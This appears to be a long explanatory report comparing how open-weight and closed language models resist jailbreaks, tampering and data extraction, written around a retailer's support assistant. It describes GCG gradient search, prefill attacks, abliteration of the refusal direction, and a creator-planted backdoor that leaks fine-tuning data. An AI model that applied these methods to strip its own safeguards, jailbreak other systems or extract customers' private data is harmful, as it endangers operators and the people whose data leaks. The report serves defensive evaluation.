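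Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate by 44.83 points, to 43.47%, and its single-prompt rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. That one setting made a bigger difference than most changes of supplier would have. Many open-weight models have a similar switch, and an operator may be tempted to turn reasoning off because it takes time and computing power. Other models may not respond as Grok did, but the retailer could test both settings on its own server.

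In the study, single prompts sometimes worked better than multi-turn attacks. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, 64.91% of single prompts succeeded, compared with 30.85% of multi-turn attacks. Single prompts also worked better against the other two Nova models.

A simple mean over the 15 closed models is 27.5%, against 64.2% for the eight open-weight ones. It would be easy to subtract one from the other and announce that openness adds 37 points of risk. The two studies can't support that, for several reasons:

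- The prompts differ. Conley and Chang's set deliberately includes prompts with a high success rate, which should have made the closed models look worse.
- The models come from different periods. Mistral Large 2 dates from July 2024, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, after developers had had another year and a half to learn about jailbreaks.
- The open-weight group includes a model with a billion parameters. The closed group consists of commercial products, including several flagships.
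- GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the first study. Conley and Chang took their success labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's work and don't describe how much of the labelling people did.
- The first study counts conversations and the second counts attacks, at about 4.8 attacks per conversation. This may be only a change of vocabulary, since 4.8 is close to the number of strategies, but the reader has to guess.

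Both studies tested models without the filters that a finished product would add, so they compare models and not complete services.

Cisco has since put more than 100 models, roughly half of them open-weight, on a single leaderboard. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that every model faces the same kinds of attack with no added guardrails, although some cloud services apply filters that Cisco can't switch off. Using a common protocol removes most of the problems above. Anthropic, a closed developer, took eight of the top ten places (*Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*). The bottom ten included models from DeepSeek, Cohere and Qwen, all tagged as open, and from xAI, whose models on the board are closed. Closed models therefore had the best results under equal conditions, but some also ranked in the bottom ten.

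### The US government's evaluations

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, published the most widely quoted comparison in September 2025. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

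The four US models in that evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Because gpt-oss is an open-weight model from a developer with a large safety team, its result would help separate the effect of openness from that of safety effort. CAISI didn't say in its announcement which of the four models produced the 8%. If gpt-oss was among them, it must have resisted jailbreaks fairly well, since an average of 8% over four models allows at most 32% for any one. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives a range of 5% to 12% for the US models, which would lower that limit further. The gap would then be between DeepSeek and the two US developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with an open-weight model on the safer side.

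CAISI's next evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered capability and censorship and reported no jailbreak test. CAISI tested jailbreaks again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. The evaluators took 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, and reported the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. The best jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past the refusal often gained little.

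The results for biology were worse. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. It also never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, even without a jailbreak. CAISI suggests that its refusals depend on openly malicious wording. If so, it could refuse a user who states a criminal purpose but do much the same work for one who doesn't mention a purpose.

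This time the US comparison models were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, all closed. CAISI ran them as the public gets them, with the developers' safeguards on, including separate classifiers for dangerous subjects. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers with no added safeguards, as a self-hosting company would receive them. The comparison is realistic for a company choosing between renting a closed model and hosting an open one without added safeguards, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. Without gpt-oss, it also can't separate the effect of openness from that of the developers' safety effort.

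Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the latest model in this series, in the summer of 2026. According to TechInformed, British and American evaluators found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise reported that its evaluations of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". In these capability tests, the evaluators simply gave the models the task. The results indicate that the models refuse too few offensive cyber requests even without a jailbreak, which is a different weakness from having refusals that a jailbreak can bypass.

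### Newer tests disagree about the same models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results depend heavily on the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry benchmarking consortium, measured how often systems gave unsafe replies. Across all systems, the rate rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one. It fell for three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, and rose by only 3.3 points for gpt-oss-120b.

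Five months earlier, in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) had tested jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. When they used jailbreaks, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every field they tested, and its answers remained detailed and competent.

Both results can be right. MLCommons averages over a set of attacks, so an attack that only confuses a model lowers the average. FAR.AI's researchers looked for attacks that worked and found three. Real attackers also look for jailbreaks that work, and drop those that fail when a better one is available. The MLCommons figure is also the difference between a model's rates of unsafe replies with and without a jailbreak. A model that often gives unsafe replies to plain requests can have a small gap, because a jailbreak has little room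 to raise the rate.

Only one of FAR.AI's three attacks was fully available to the retailer's customer. The other two required control of the system message, and one of them also required control of the start of the model's reply. A sensibly configured server doesn't give customers control of either. But the attack that customers could use was the most successful of the three, with a 100% success rate. It was a public jailbreak that someone had written for the previous DeepSeek model and shared on social media, and it worked without modification after about 15 minutes of effort. A hosted provider could choose to block such a text for all its customers at once, while the retailer would have to hear about it first and then add its own filter.

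Commercial rankings are no steadier. F5, which sells application security products, publishes an index of resistance to common attacks (higher is better). In July 2026 it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58, far below the 81.13 of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and the 93.08 of Claude Sonnet 5. That score is hard to reconcile with CAISI's fairly favorable assessment of GLM-5.2 in the same month. By August, according to F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B had risen to 93.18, just above the closed GPT-5.4 Mini, and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra scored 94.65. A published model's weights don't change on their own, so Qwen's 12-point rise in a month probably reflects a change in the test.

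The index's scores are not comparable over time, so they are not good evidence that open-weight models have improved. In 2025 CalypsoAI, which then ran the index, saw a widening gap between the best open and closed models, with Qwen and Meta scoring only 63 and 57. MLCommons researchers warn against this kind of comparison in their own results. Their previous version found that jailbreaks raised unsafe replies by 19.8 points for text models, and the new one found 7.57. They say the drop is not direct evidence of safer models because the systems, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed.

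Older tests have a different problem, which is that many models now get nearly perfect scores on them. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude with three open-weight models and found that three of the four, including at least two open-weight ones, refused 96% to 99% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. A buyer who looked only at those scores would see almost no difference between these open-weight models and Claude, and would learn little about how they handle newer attacks.

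### Whether openness, size or developer effort explains the results

Model size doesn't reliably predict resistance to jailbreaks. Among the closed models, about 12% of Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, half the rate for the full GPT-5.4. CalypsoAI similarly found the smallest GPT-5 model to be the most secure of its family. But Nova Micro did much worse than the larger Claude models, and Kimi K3 refused little despite having 2.8 trillion parameters. A small model may also look safe because it can't do what the attacker wants, as perhaps happened with Gemma 3 1B. That protection would disappear as small models improve.

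The developer's choices matter more than whether a model's weights are open. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested two open-weight models from DeepSeek and found that jailbreaks succeeded 9.60% of the time against V3.2 but 45.33% against V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for demanding reasoning. The models share a developer and both have open weights, so neither fact can explain the difference. The result also suggests that reasoning doesn't automatically make a model safer, even if it seemed to help when Cisco turned it on in Grok.

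Cisco also attributes its own results to how much effort developers put into safety. Mistral warned users that its model "does not have any moderation mechanisms", Meta left it to those who build on Llama to tailor safety to their needs, and both companies' models did poorly in conversation. This explanation is plausible, but Cisco inferred the effort mainly from the companies' technical reports, which can understate or overstate how careful the work was.

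gpt-oss is still the best available example for separating the effect of openness from the effect of a developer's safety work. In Cisco's study, the smaller version tied with Microsoft's Phi-4 for the lowest attack success rate with single prompts and had the second-lowest rate in conversations. The MLCommons and XLab results also favour the family. In a test of agents, however, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found gpt-oss-120b weaker than every proprietary model it compared, with 70.0% of direct attacks succeeding. Developers can evidently release an open-weight model that resists many jailbreaks in chat, but nobody has yet shown one matching the best closed models across different kinds of test, including tests where the attacker adapts.

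Developers may also put less effort into training open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, because they know that others can remove the refusals or because they expect operators to add filters. If so, that lower effort will make open-weight models easier to jailbreak on average, although an operator needs only one good model.

To find that model, the retailer would do better to test two or three candidates than to rely on a ranking. It should test them over whole conversations, with its own fine-tuning and system prompt and the reasoning setting it intends to use. The tests should also cover the attacks that matter to the retailer, such as attempts to get a refund larger than the item's price. Public tests mostly use requests for things like malware, hate speech and fraud, which developers train models to refuse. Developers don't train models to refuse excessive refunds, so a model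 with an excellent jailbreak score may still approve them.

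## What an attacker gains from having a copy of the weights

A dishonest customer can't change the model on the retailer's server, but can download the public model it came from and practise attacks on it. Even fifty thousand attempts on a home computer won't appear in the retailer's log, as failed attempts in the chat window would. The attacker can also use methods that require reading or changing the model's internals, which can't be done through a chat window.

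These methods threaten the retailer only if they produce text, because the chat window accepts nothing else. An attacker who finds text that makes their own copy of the model misbehave can paste it into the chat, but an attacker who edits the model has no way to get the edited version onto the retailer's server.

### Searching for an attack text with gradients

The best-known white-box method does produce text. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It exploits the fact that a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. The attacker takes a harmful request *x* and chooses an agreeable opening *y* for the reply. A program then searches for extra text *s* that, when added to the request, makes this opening as likely as possible:

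maximise over *s*: *p*_θ(*y* | *x*, *s*)

Here θ is the model's weights, and *p*_θ is the probability that the model begins its reply with *y*. An attacker with the weights can calculate a gradient to estimate which token changes in the text *s* would raise that probability most, while an attacker without them has to guess. The attacker's program tests the promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Finding *s* for a single request can take thousands of runs of the model, and the resulting text often looks like gibberish.

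The formula also shows why the text may fail on the live service. The attacker optimised it for the public weights, with little or no text before the request. The retailer has since fine-tuned those weights and perhaps compressed them to save memory. Its model also receives a system prompt and other text before the request, which the attacker has never seen.

### How well attacks transfer to fine-tuned models

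Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how well attacks on open-weight models still work after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on each of five ordinary tasks, including following instructions, writing code and solving maths problems. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with 100 harmful requests. In the main test, the attacker had the public model but could not send messages to the fine-tuned one while preparing the attack. The first three columns of figures below give average success against the fine-tuned models. The last gives the success of PAIR, a text-only method, against the original public models.

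| Public model | Gradient search on the fine-tuned model itself | Gradient search on the public copy | Tan and colleagues' method on the public copy | PAIR, without the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% | 47% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 41% |
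| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% | 38% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% | 29% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% | 41% |

Gradient search on the copy succeeded about 22% of the time on average, versus 50% when the attacker could search on the fine-tuned model itself. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the method's success rate by more than half.

The researchers' own method more than recovers that loss. They made several fine-tuned versions of the public model and recorded which attack texts still worked on them. They then trained simple classifiers to predict this from the public model's internal activity as it read each text. For Llama 2 7B, classifiers using activity from the deeper half of the network were right about 75% of the time or more. The search edits candidate texts at random and keeps those that produce internal activity suggesting they will work on fine-tuned versions.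 It takes about three minutes per text, compared with about ten for GCG.

So the retailer shouldn't count on fine-tuning for protection. Tan and colleagues also tried lighter fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the model, and their attack's success rate hardly changed. Further training on a model of human preferences lowered the average success rate from 75% to 67%. Compression made almost no difference, with an average of 74% for models stored at 4 bits per number and 76% at 8 bits.

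The experiments did not include a long, secret system prompt like the retailer's. The closest test added a safety reminder to the system prompt, which the attack had not been designed to overcome. The reminder lowered the attack's success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points for seven of the eight model families and by 19 for Qwen2.5. A real system prompt changes the context much more than a reminder, so it might interfere more. But an attacker can write a plausible imitation of the retailer's prompt and practise with that.

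The attacker first needs to know which model to download. To reassure customers, some companies announce which model they use, and Tan and colleagues cite research that identified a service's base model from its replies with over 90% accuracy. A wrong guess doesn't necessarily stop the attack, since Tan and colleagues' method often succeeded more than 60% of the time even when the attacker had practised on an unrelated model.

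A filter that rejects improbable text can catch the gibberish that gradient search tends to produce, but it stopped none of the texts from the newer method, which read more like ordinary language. Detectors that use a model's gradients are another possible defense. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) found that one such detector was much less accurate on real conversations than on synthetic ones.

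Tan and colleagues propose a defence in which the operator secretly rearranges and rescales the model's weights before fine-tuning. This cut their attack's success rate to between 16% and 34%. The rearranged model responds to every prompt exactly as the original did, so any protection must arise because the later fine-tuning proceeds differently. Other researchers should replicate this result before anyone relies on the defence.

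All of these models are small and at least two years old, and a classifier built on Llama 2 judged the replies. The results show that attacks can transfer from a public model to private models derived from it, but are a poor guide to how often that would happen with a large reasoning model released this year.

### How much the weights add to text-only attacks

People can also jailbreak closed models by typing into a chat window, so the fair measure of the risk added by open weights is how much more an attacker can do with the weights than without them.

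The last column of the table allows a rough comparison. PAIR has one language model write attack prompts for another and revise them based on the replies, so it works on closed models too. In five of the eight families, it did better than gradient search (GCG) on a public copy, so an attacker limited to GCG would have gained nothing from the weights. But Tan and colleagues' method beat PAIR by 30 to 72 points.

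That gap probably overstates how much the weights help an attacker today. PAIR is an early method, and newer text-only attacks do far better than 4% against Llama models. Cisco's conversations succeeded 87% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, although with different requests and a different judge. If text-only attacks already succeed on a share *q* of requests, the weights can add at most 1 − *q*. A public jailbreak succeeded on every request in one test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the weights could add nothing there. Cisco's conversations failed about 60% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, so the weights could add up to about 60 percentage points. Access to the weights may therefore help attackers most against the models that are best trained to refuse.

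If the retailer rented a closed model, an attacker could still rehearse by renting the same one, though the provider might notice and close the account. Zou and colleagues also found that texts from gradient search on open models sometimes worked on closed ones, but this kind of transfer can be weak. When Tan and colleagues used texts optimised on Llama 2 7B and a close relative, the texts succeeded 40.2% of the time against descendants of Llama 2 7B and between 0.6% and 21.8% of the time against descendants of the other seven models.

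On this evidence, the objection is partly right. An attacker with the weights can test attacks in private and use a better method to search for them, which are real advantages over having only a chat window. The size of these advantages for current models is unknown, because measuring them would require comparing the best text-only attack with the best white-box attack on the same fine-tuned model.

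### Writing the start of the model's reply

GCG searches for text that will make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. An attacker who controls the software running the model can instead write the beginning of the reply directly, a technique called prefilling. The model continues from that opening as if the model had written it. Training to refuse has its strongest effect on the first few words of a reply, which prefilling replaces.

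Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on models from six developers. They tried five versions of each kind on 179 harmful requests, or 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success only if two separate guard models both classified the reply as harmful. For most of the large models, at least one attempt succeeded on nearly every request. Qwen3-Next in its reasoning mode did best, but still gave harmful help on 75% of requests.

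Trying 115 times would help an attacker even without prefilling, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefilled opening. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply to 83% of requests, which suggests that repetition alone is nearly enough to defeat its safeguards. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next were much more resistant until prefilling was used.

The wording of the opening matters a lot. Stock phrases of agreement worked only 19.6% of the time on average across six large models, while openings that imitated internal system messages worked 73.7% of the time. This helps explain why *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found prefilling rather weak. It used one fixed, generic opening, which raised the rate of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B only from 13% to 20% on one set of requests.

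For most reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. Harmful material then usually appeared in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. An operator that hides raw reasoning from customers would also hide most of that material. This version of the attack succeeded only 25% of the time against the larger gpt-oss model, but the rate rose to at least 99% when the researchers left the reasoning empty and wrote the start of the final answer instead. Without its reasoning, the model scored 10 to 54 points lower on a maths test with almost every kind of opening, but many harmful requests depend more on recall than on calculation.

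A customer can use prefilling against the retailer only if the interface allows it. The web application normally puts everything the customer types into the user's part of the string. But a customer can prefill a reply if the retailer also offers a programming interface that accepts half-written replies, or if it lets customers type the special tokens that mark who is speaking. The retailer can prevent this by accepting only user messages and stripping special tokens from them. An intruder who reaches the model server directly may still be able to prefill replies. Several providers of hosted models also support prefilling, so using a closed model doesn't rule it out.

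### Attacks that work only on the attacker's own copy

Some of the most dramatic attacks on open-weight models cannot be used directly against a service. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, October 2026) reported a 100% success rate on 100 harmful prompts for each of six small models. A model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attack added random noise to those numbers and reran the model until it produced something harmful, which typically took less than a minute.

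The perfect score needs qualification. Two of the six models had already complied with at least 97 of the 100 prompts when the researchers sent each prompt 20 times without noise. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, needed up to 160 runs on its hardest prompts, while the competing methods got 20 runs each. Within 20 runs, noise got the model to comply with 93 prompts, and three of the five competing methods did better.

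None of this helps a customer of the retailer, who can only send text. The server looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table, and no message can add noise to that table.

Abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse by editing its weights, also stays on the attacker's machine. It rests on a geometric discovery that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. At each layer of the network, a model's internal state is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Harmful prompts tend to put the state in one region and harmless prompts in another. An arrow from the average harmless state to the average harmful one gives the refusal direction, *r*. If *r* has length 1, one can remove it from any state *h* by calculating

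*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

The product *h* · *r* measures how far the state extends along the arrow, and the formula subtracts that amount, much as flattening an object onto the floor removes its height but keeps its length and width. Arditi and colleagues found that a model largely stops refusing when this one direction is removed, while everything else it knows remains mostly intact. Abliteration builds the subtraction permanently into the weights, so anyone can share the edited model as an ordinary file.

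Kuo and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and raised the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful reply from 7% to 97%. They made up to 96 edited versions of the model and counted a request as successful if any version complied, so an attacker using a single edited version would succeed somewhat less often.

An abliterated copy can still help attack someone else's service, because it will write attack text without refusing. Struppek and colleagues used an abliterated Gemma model to write most of their openings. But an attacker can use such a copy against any target, including a closed model, so the retailer's choice of model makes little difference here.

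### How operators weaken their own models

These edits affect the retailer if it installs an edited model itself. It might do so by mistake, or on purpose, for instance because the original refuses innocent questions about kitchen knives or drain cleaner. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are in circulation. A stranger's copy might also contain a backdoor.

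A company can lose a model's safeguards without downloading anything suspicious. The retailer's support tickets contain many helpful replies and probably few refusals. Training on them makes the model more likely to give helpful replies in general, and can remove some of its tendency to refuse.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested models after fine-tuning on harmless data and after deliberate tampering, scoring replies from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they helped with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 is closer to a worst case than to a typical result, because the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and reported the most harmful one that preserved the model's general ability.

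Adding refusals to the training data may keep a model refusing plain harmful requests, but it did less against a determined attacker. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, the success of their attack fell by 3 to 20 points, depending on the model.

The effects of merging and compression on safety are less well measured. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models to get the skills of each, and the merged model may inherit the weakest safeguards among them. Compression either stores each weight less precisely (quantisation) or deletes weights that seem unimportant (pruning). Casper and colleagues cite research in which each of these techniques weakened a model's safety, but they don't say by how much.

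Tan and colleagues' attack worked about equally well with and without quantisation, which offers some reassurance about compressed models. However, because the attack succeeds three times in four, their test could miss a modest loss of safeguards. The retailer would learn more by sending plain harmful requests and known jailbreaks to the exact file it intends to serve, and by repeating the test whenever it fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model.

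### Training models to resist tampering

Developers want to release models whose safeguards survive changes to the weights. One method, TAR, simulates malicious fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterwards. Another, SEAM, ties harmful and useful abilities together, so that training the model to do harm also damages its general performance.

Both methods are designed to resist an attacker who fine-tunes the model, but Kuo and colleagues used abliteration instead. On one set of harmful requests, the share of harmful replies rose from 2% to 73% for a SEAM model, and from 5% to 26% for a TAR model. The researchers then included abliteration in the training, which cut the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%. *INSEP (2026)*, published in November, goes further by trying to make the refusal direction impossible to separate from the rest of the model's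 activity. It also trains against prefilling with 86 different openings.

TAR resists tampering but makes the model much less capable. Hossain and colleagues found that a TAR version of Llama 3 8B Instruct scored about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with roughly 45% for the original. Few companies would accept that drop in a support assistant. For each of the 21 models the researchers tested, including five with added defences, they found at least one form of tampering that raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 with little further loss of ability. Larger models were no safer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

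Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning, but according to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have generally broken them within several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so current methods barely inconvenience a determined attacker.

A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this works best for whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and poorly for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It would not help with the retailer's refund problem, because approving a refund takes no specialised knowledge.

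Tamper resistance might be more useful to the retailer as protection against its own mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also tried a milder form of fine-tuning, with at most 64 steps and harmful material in only 2% of the data, which is closer to what might happen if some abusive conversations slipped into a batch of support tickets. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this case, the harmfulness score after fine-tuning fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 for the base version of Llama 3 8B. Booster remained largely ineffective against full-strength malicious fine-tuning on every model they tried.

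## What data can be extracted from a deployed model

Some attackers want the data behind a model and don't care whether it refuses harmful requests. At the retailer, that data is in four places, and open weights affect each one differently.

| Data | Where the retailer keeps it | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text, mostly from the web and books | In the weights that the developer published | Anyone can search for it in their own copy |
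| Fine-tuning data, here old support tickets | In the retailer's private version of the weights | Whoever created the base model may have prepared it to leak |
| The system prompt and retrieved records | In the text that the application assembles for each request | Very little, except that an attacker can practise on a copy |
| Other customers' requests | In the server's cache, for a while | The retailer has to configure the cache itself |

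Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a fix for one location does not protect the others. Training methods that limit memorisation won't help if the document search returns somebody else's file to a customer.

### Pre-training text

A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way, including by reading the weights. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to output the passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions and treats extraction as proof of memorisation, since a long, distinctive passage could hardly have come from anywhere but the weights.

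One study measured extraction by giving a model 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability *q* that it would continue with exactly the next 50. *q* is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as passages get longer. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, *q* would be only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The study counted a passage as extracted if *q* was at least 0.1%.

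The probability that *n* samples include the passage at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, by the formula for repeated attempts. At *q* = 0.001, about 693 samples give an even chance of success, and about 3,000 give a 95% chance. The attacker can send the same prompt every time and the server samples each response independently, so the formula fits here better than it does for jailbreaks, where it is only a rough guide.

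An attacker who doesn't already know the passage also can't tell the one correct continuation from the other 692. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues addressed this by sampling large amounts of text and using statistical tests to pick out what the model had probably memorised. According to *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from closed models such as ChatGPT in 2023, so closed weights and training as a polite assistant had not prevented extraction.

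A model that has memorised little text on average can still have memorised nearly all of a particular book. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a large book collection, but about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given the first few words, it regenerated the whole novel almost word for word. It had also memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size.

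The researchers checked their method on books published after the Llama models' training ended, and it found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so the high figures are unlikely to come from lucky guesses. If anything, the figure of 693 samples overstates the difficulty for someone who controls the software. Cooper and colleagues report that in their later work, passages near the 0.1% threshold often came out nearly verbatim on the first try. One way to get this result is to have the program search for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random.

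Serving an open-weight model adds very little to the exposure of its pre-training text, whether that text is a novel or somebody's phone number. An attacker who wants to extract such text from Llama can download the model, choose the settings and run it for as long as they like without appearing in anyone else's logs. A retailer's Llama server would give them the same text more slowly, with a system prompt that could interfere.

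The retailer does face a legal risk, because its assistant could reproduce copyrighted text for a customer, and a company that hosts its own model may have no indemnity from a provider. Cooper and colleagues also raise the possibility of a court treating a model as an infringing copy and ordering copies destroyed, although US courts had not been receptive to the idea that a model is a derivative work. Such an order would weaken one reason for self-hosting, which is that nobody can take the model away.

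### Fine-tuning data

The support tickets are the retailer's main risk. They contain names, addresses, complaints and customers' reasons for needing refunds. No public model contains them, so an attacker has to get them from the retailer, either through the chat window or by stealing the fine-tuned model file.

Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a passage. In the book experiments, even Microsoft's Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages from one such book. Those passages were quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, which appear all over the internet. Support tickets may contain more repetition than their owner realises, because an email reply often quotes the whole thread below it. A customer who wrote six times about the same problem may have left the same address in the training data twenty times.

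Repeated training passes have a similar effect. Companies commonly fine-tune on a small dataset several times over, so the model sees every ticket repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues measured leakage after each of ten passes and found that it generally rose, but more slowly after the seventh or eighth. They used a model altered to leak, so the exact curve may not apply to an ordinary one. Larger models also tend to memorise more.

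The private parts of a ticket are often short, which makes them easier to extract. If a model gives each correct token a 90% probability, it will produce a 50-token paragraph about once in 200 tries, but a ten-token address about once in three. The attacker still has to find a prompt that leads up to the address.

An ordinary fine-tuned model may reveal some of its training data when asked. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B for five passes on 5,000 public examples, each a user's request and a reply, and then asked it to repeat requests from its training. It reproduced either 5.0% or 9.1% of them exactly; the paper gives both figures for what appears to be the same test. The examples include short general-knowledge questions, and the model may have guessed some of those by luck. Still, if the examples had been customer support tickets, 5% would be 250 customers' messages.

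### How a model's creator could steal the tickets

That test was the baseline for Zhang and colleagues' main question, which was whether the creator of an open-weight model could prepare it to leak the data a customer later trained it on. In their scenario, the creator publishes a model, waits for a company to fine-tune and deploy it, and then sends it messages like any other user.

A model's creator can plant a backdoor before release that exposes data later used to fine-tune the model. The creator trains the model on a special instruction that contains a word such as "What". The model learns to respond by repeating, exactly, a user request from its training data that begins with that word, or by saying that there is no such request. The creator can teach this only with its own data, but the model learns a general habit of repeating requests it was trained on. When a retailer fine-tunes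 the model on support tickets, the habit survives, and the instruction now makes the model repeat customers' requests from those tickets.

The researchers built the backdoor into four models using 5,000 general examples, then fine-tuned each model on another 5,000, with almost no overlap between the two sets. They scored each attempt by how far it matched a real request from the first token onwards, relative to the length of the two texts. An exact copy scores 100%. The table shows scores for one of the two main datasets, a set of general instructions.

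| Model | Average attempt, ordinary model | Average attempt, backdoored | Best of ten, ordinary model | Best of ten, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 27.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 33.0% | 81.3% |

An attacker who knew which words began real requests recovered up to 94.9% of 5,000 requests exactly from a 32-billion-parameter model. In a more realistic test, the attacker used a public list of common opening words and still recovered up to 76.3% exactly.

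These results required many messages. The realistic test drew 2,000 replies for each opening word, so a list of 50 words would require up to 100,000 replies. The 94.9% result used about a million samples, 200 times the number of requests to recover. However, 15,000 samples were enough to recover about 40% of the requests from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One account capped at 100 messages a day would need five months to collect that many. The retailer can therefore slow the attack with the same limits that hinder jailbreaking, although an attacker could open more accounts.

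Testing the model before deployment probably won't reveal the backdoor, because the altered models did as well as the originals on standard tests, and sometimes slightly better. An operator could ask a model to repeat its training data and see whether it is unusually good at this. This check exposed the backdoor when the secret instruction was in plain English. When the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, the backdoored model responded almost normally to requests in ordinary words. Neither compressing the fine-tuned model nor using a lighter form of fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

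Zhang and colleagues made these models themselves, so their results show that the attack is possible but not how many published models contain such a backdoor. A creator who could plant this behaviour could plant others, such as stealing credentials. The attack recovers only the users' side of each example, which in the retailer's case contains customers' complaints. The researchers considered this the valuable side because a competitor could write new answers to the old questions.

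### Keeping the tickets out of the weights

The easiest remedy in the study is to change a training setting. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the text of each example. Several popular training tools train the model to predict the user's message as well as the reply, even though the assistant only has to write replies. If the operator turns off training on the user's message, the model gets no practice at reproducing it. This change lowered the average score for the backdoored Qwen 7B from 29.8% to 5.2%, below that of the ordinary model in the table.

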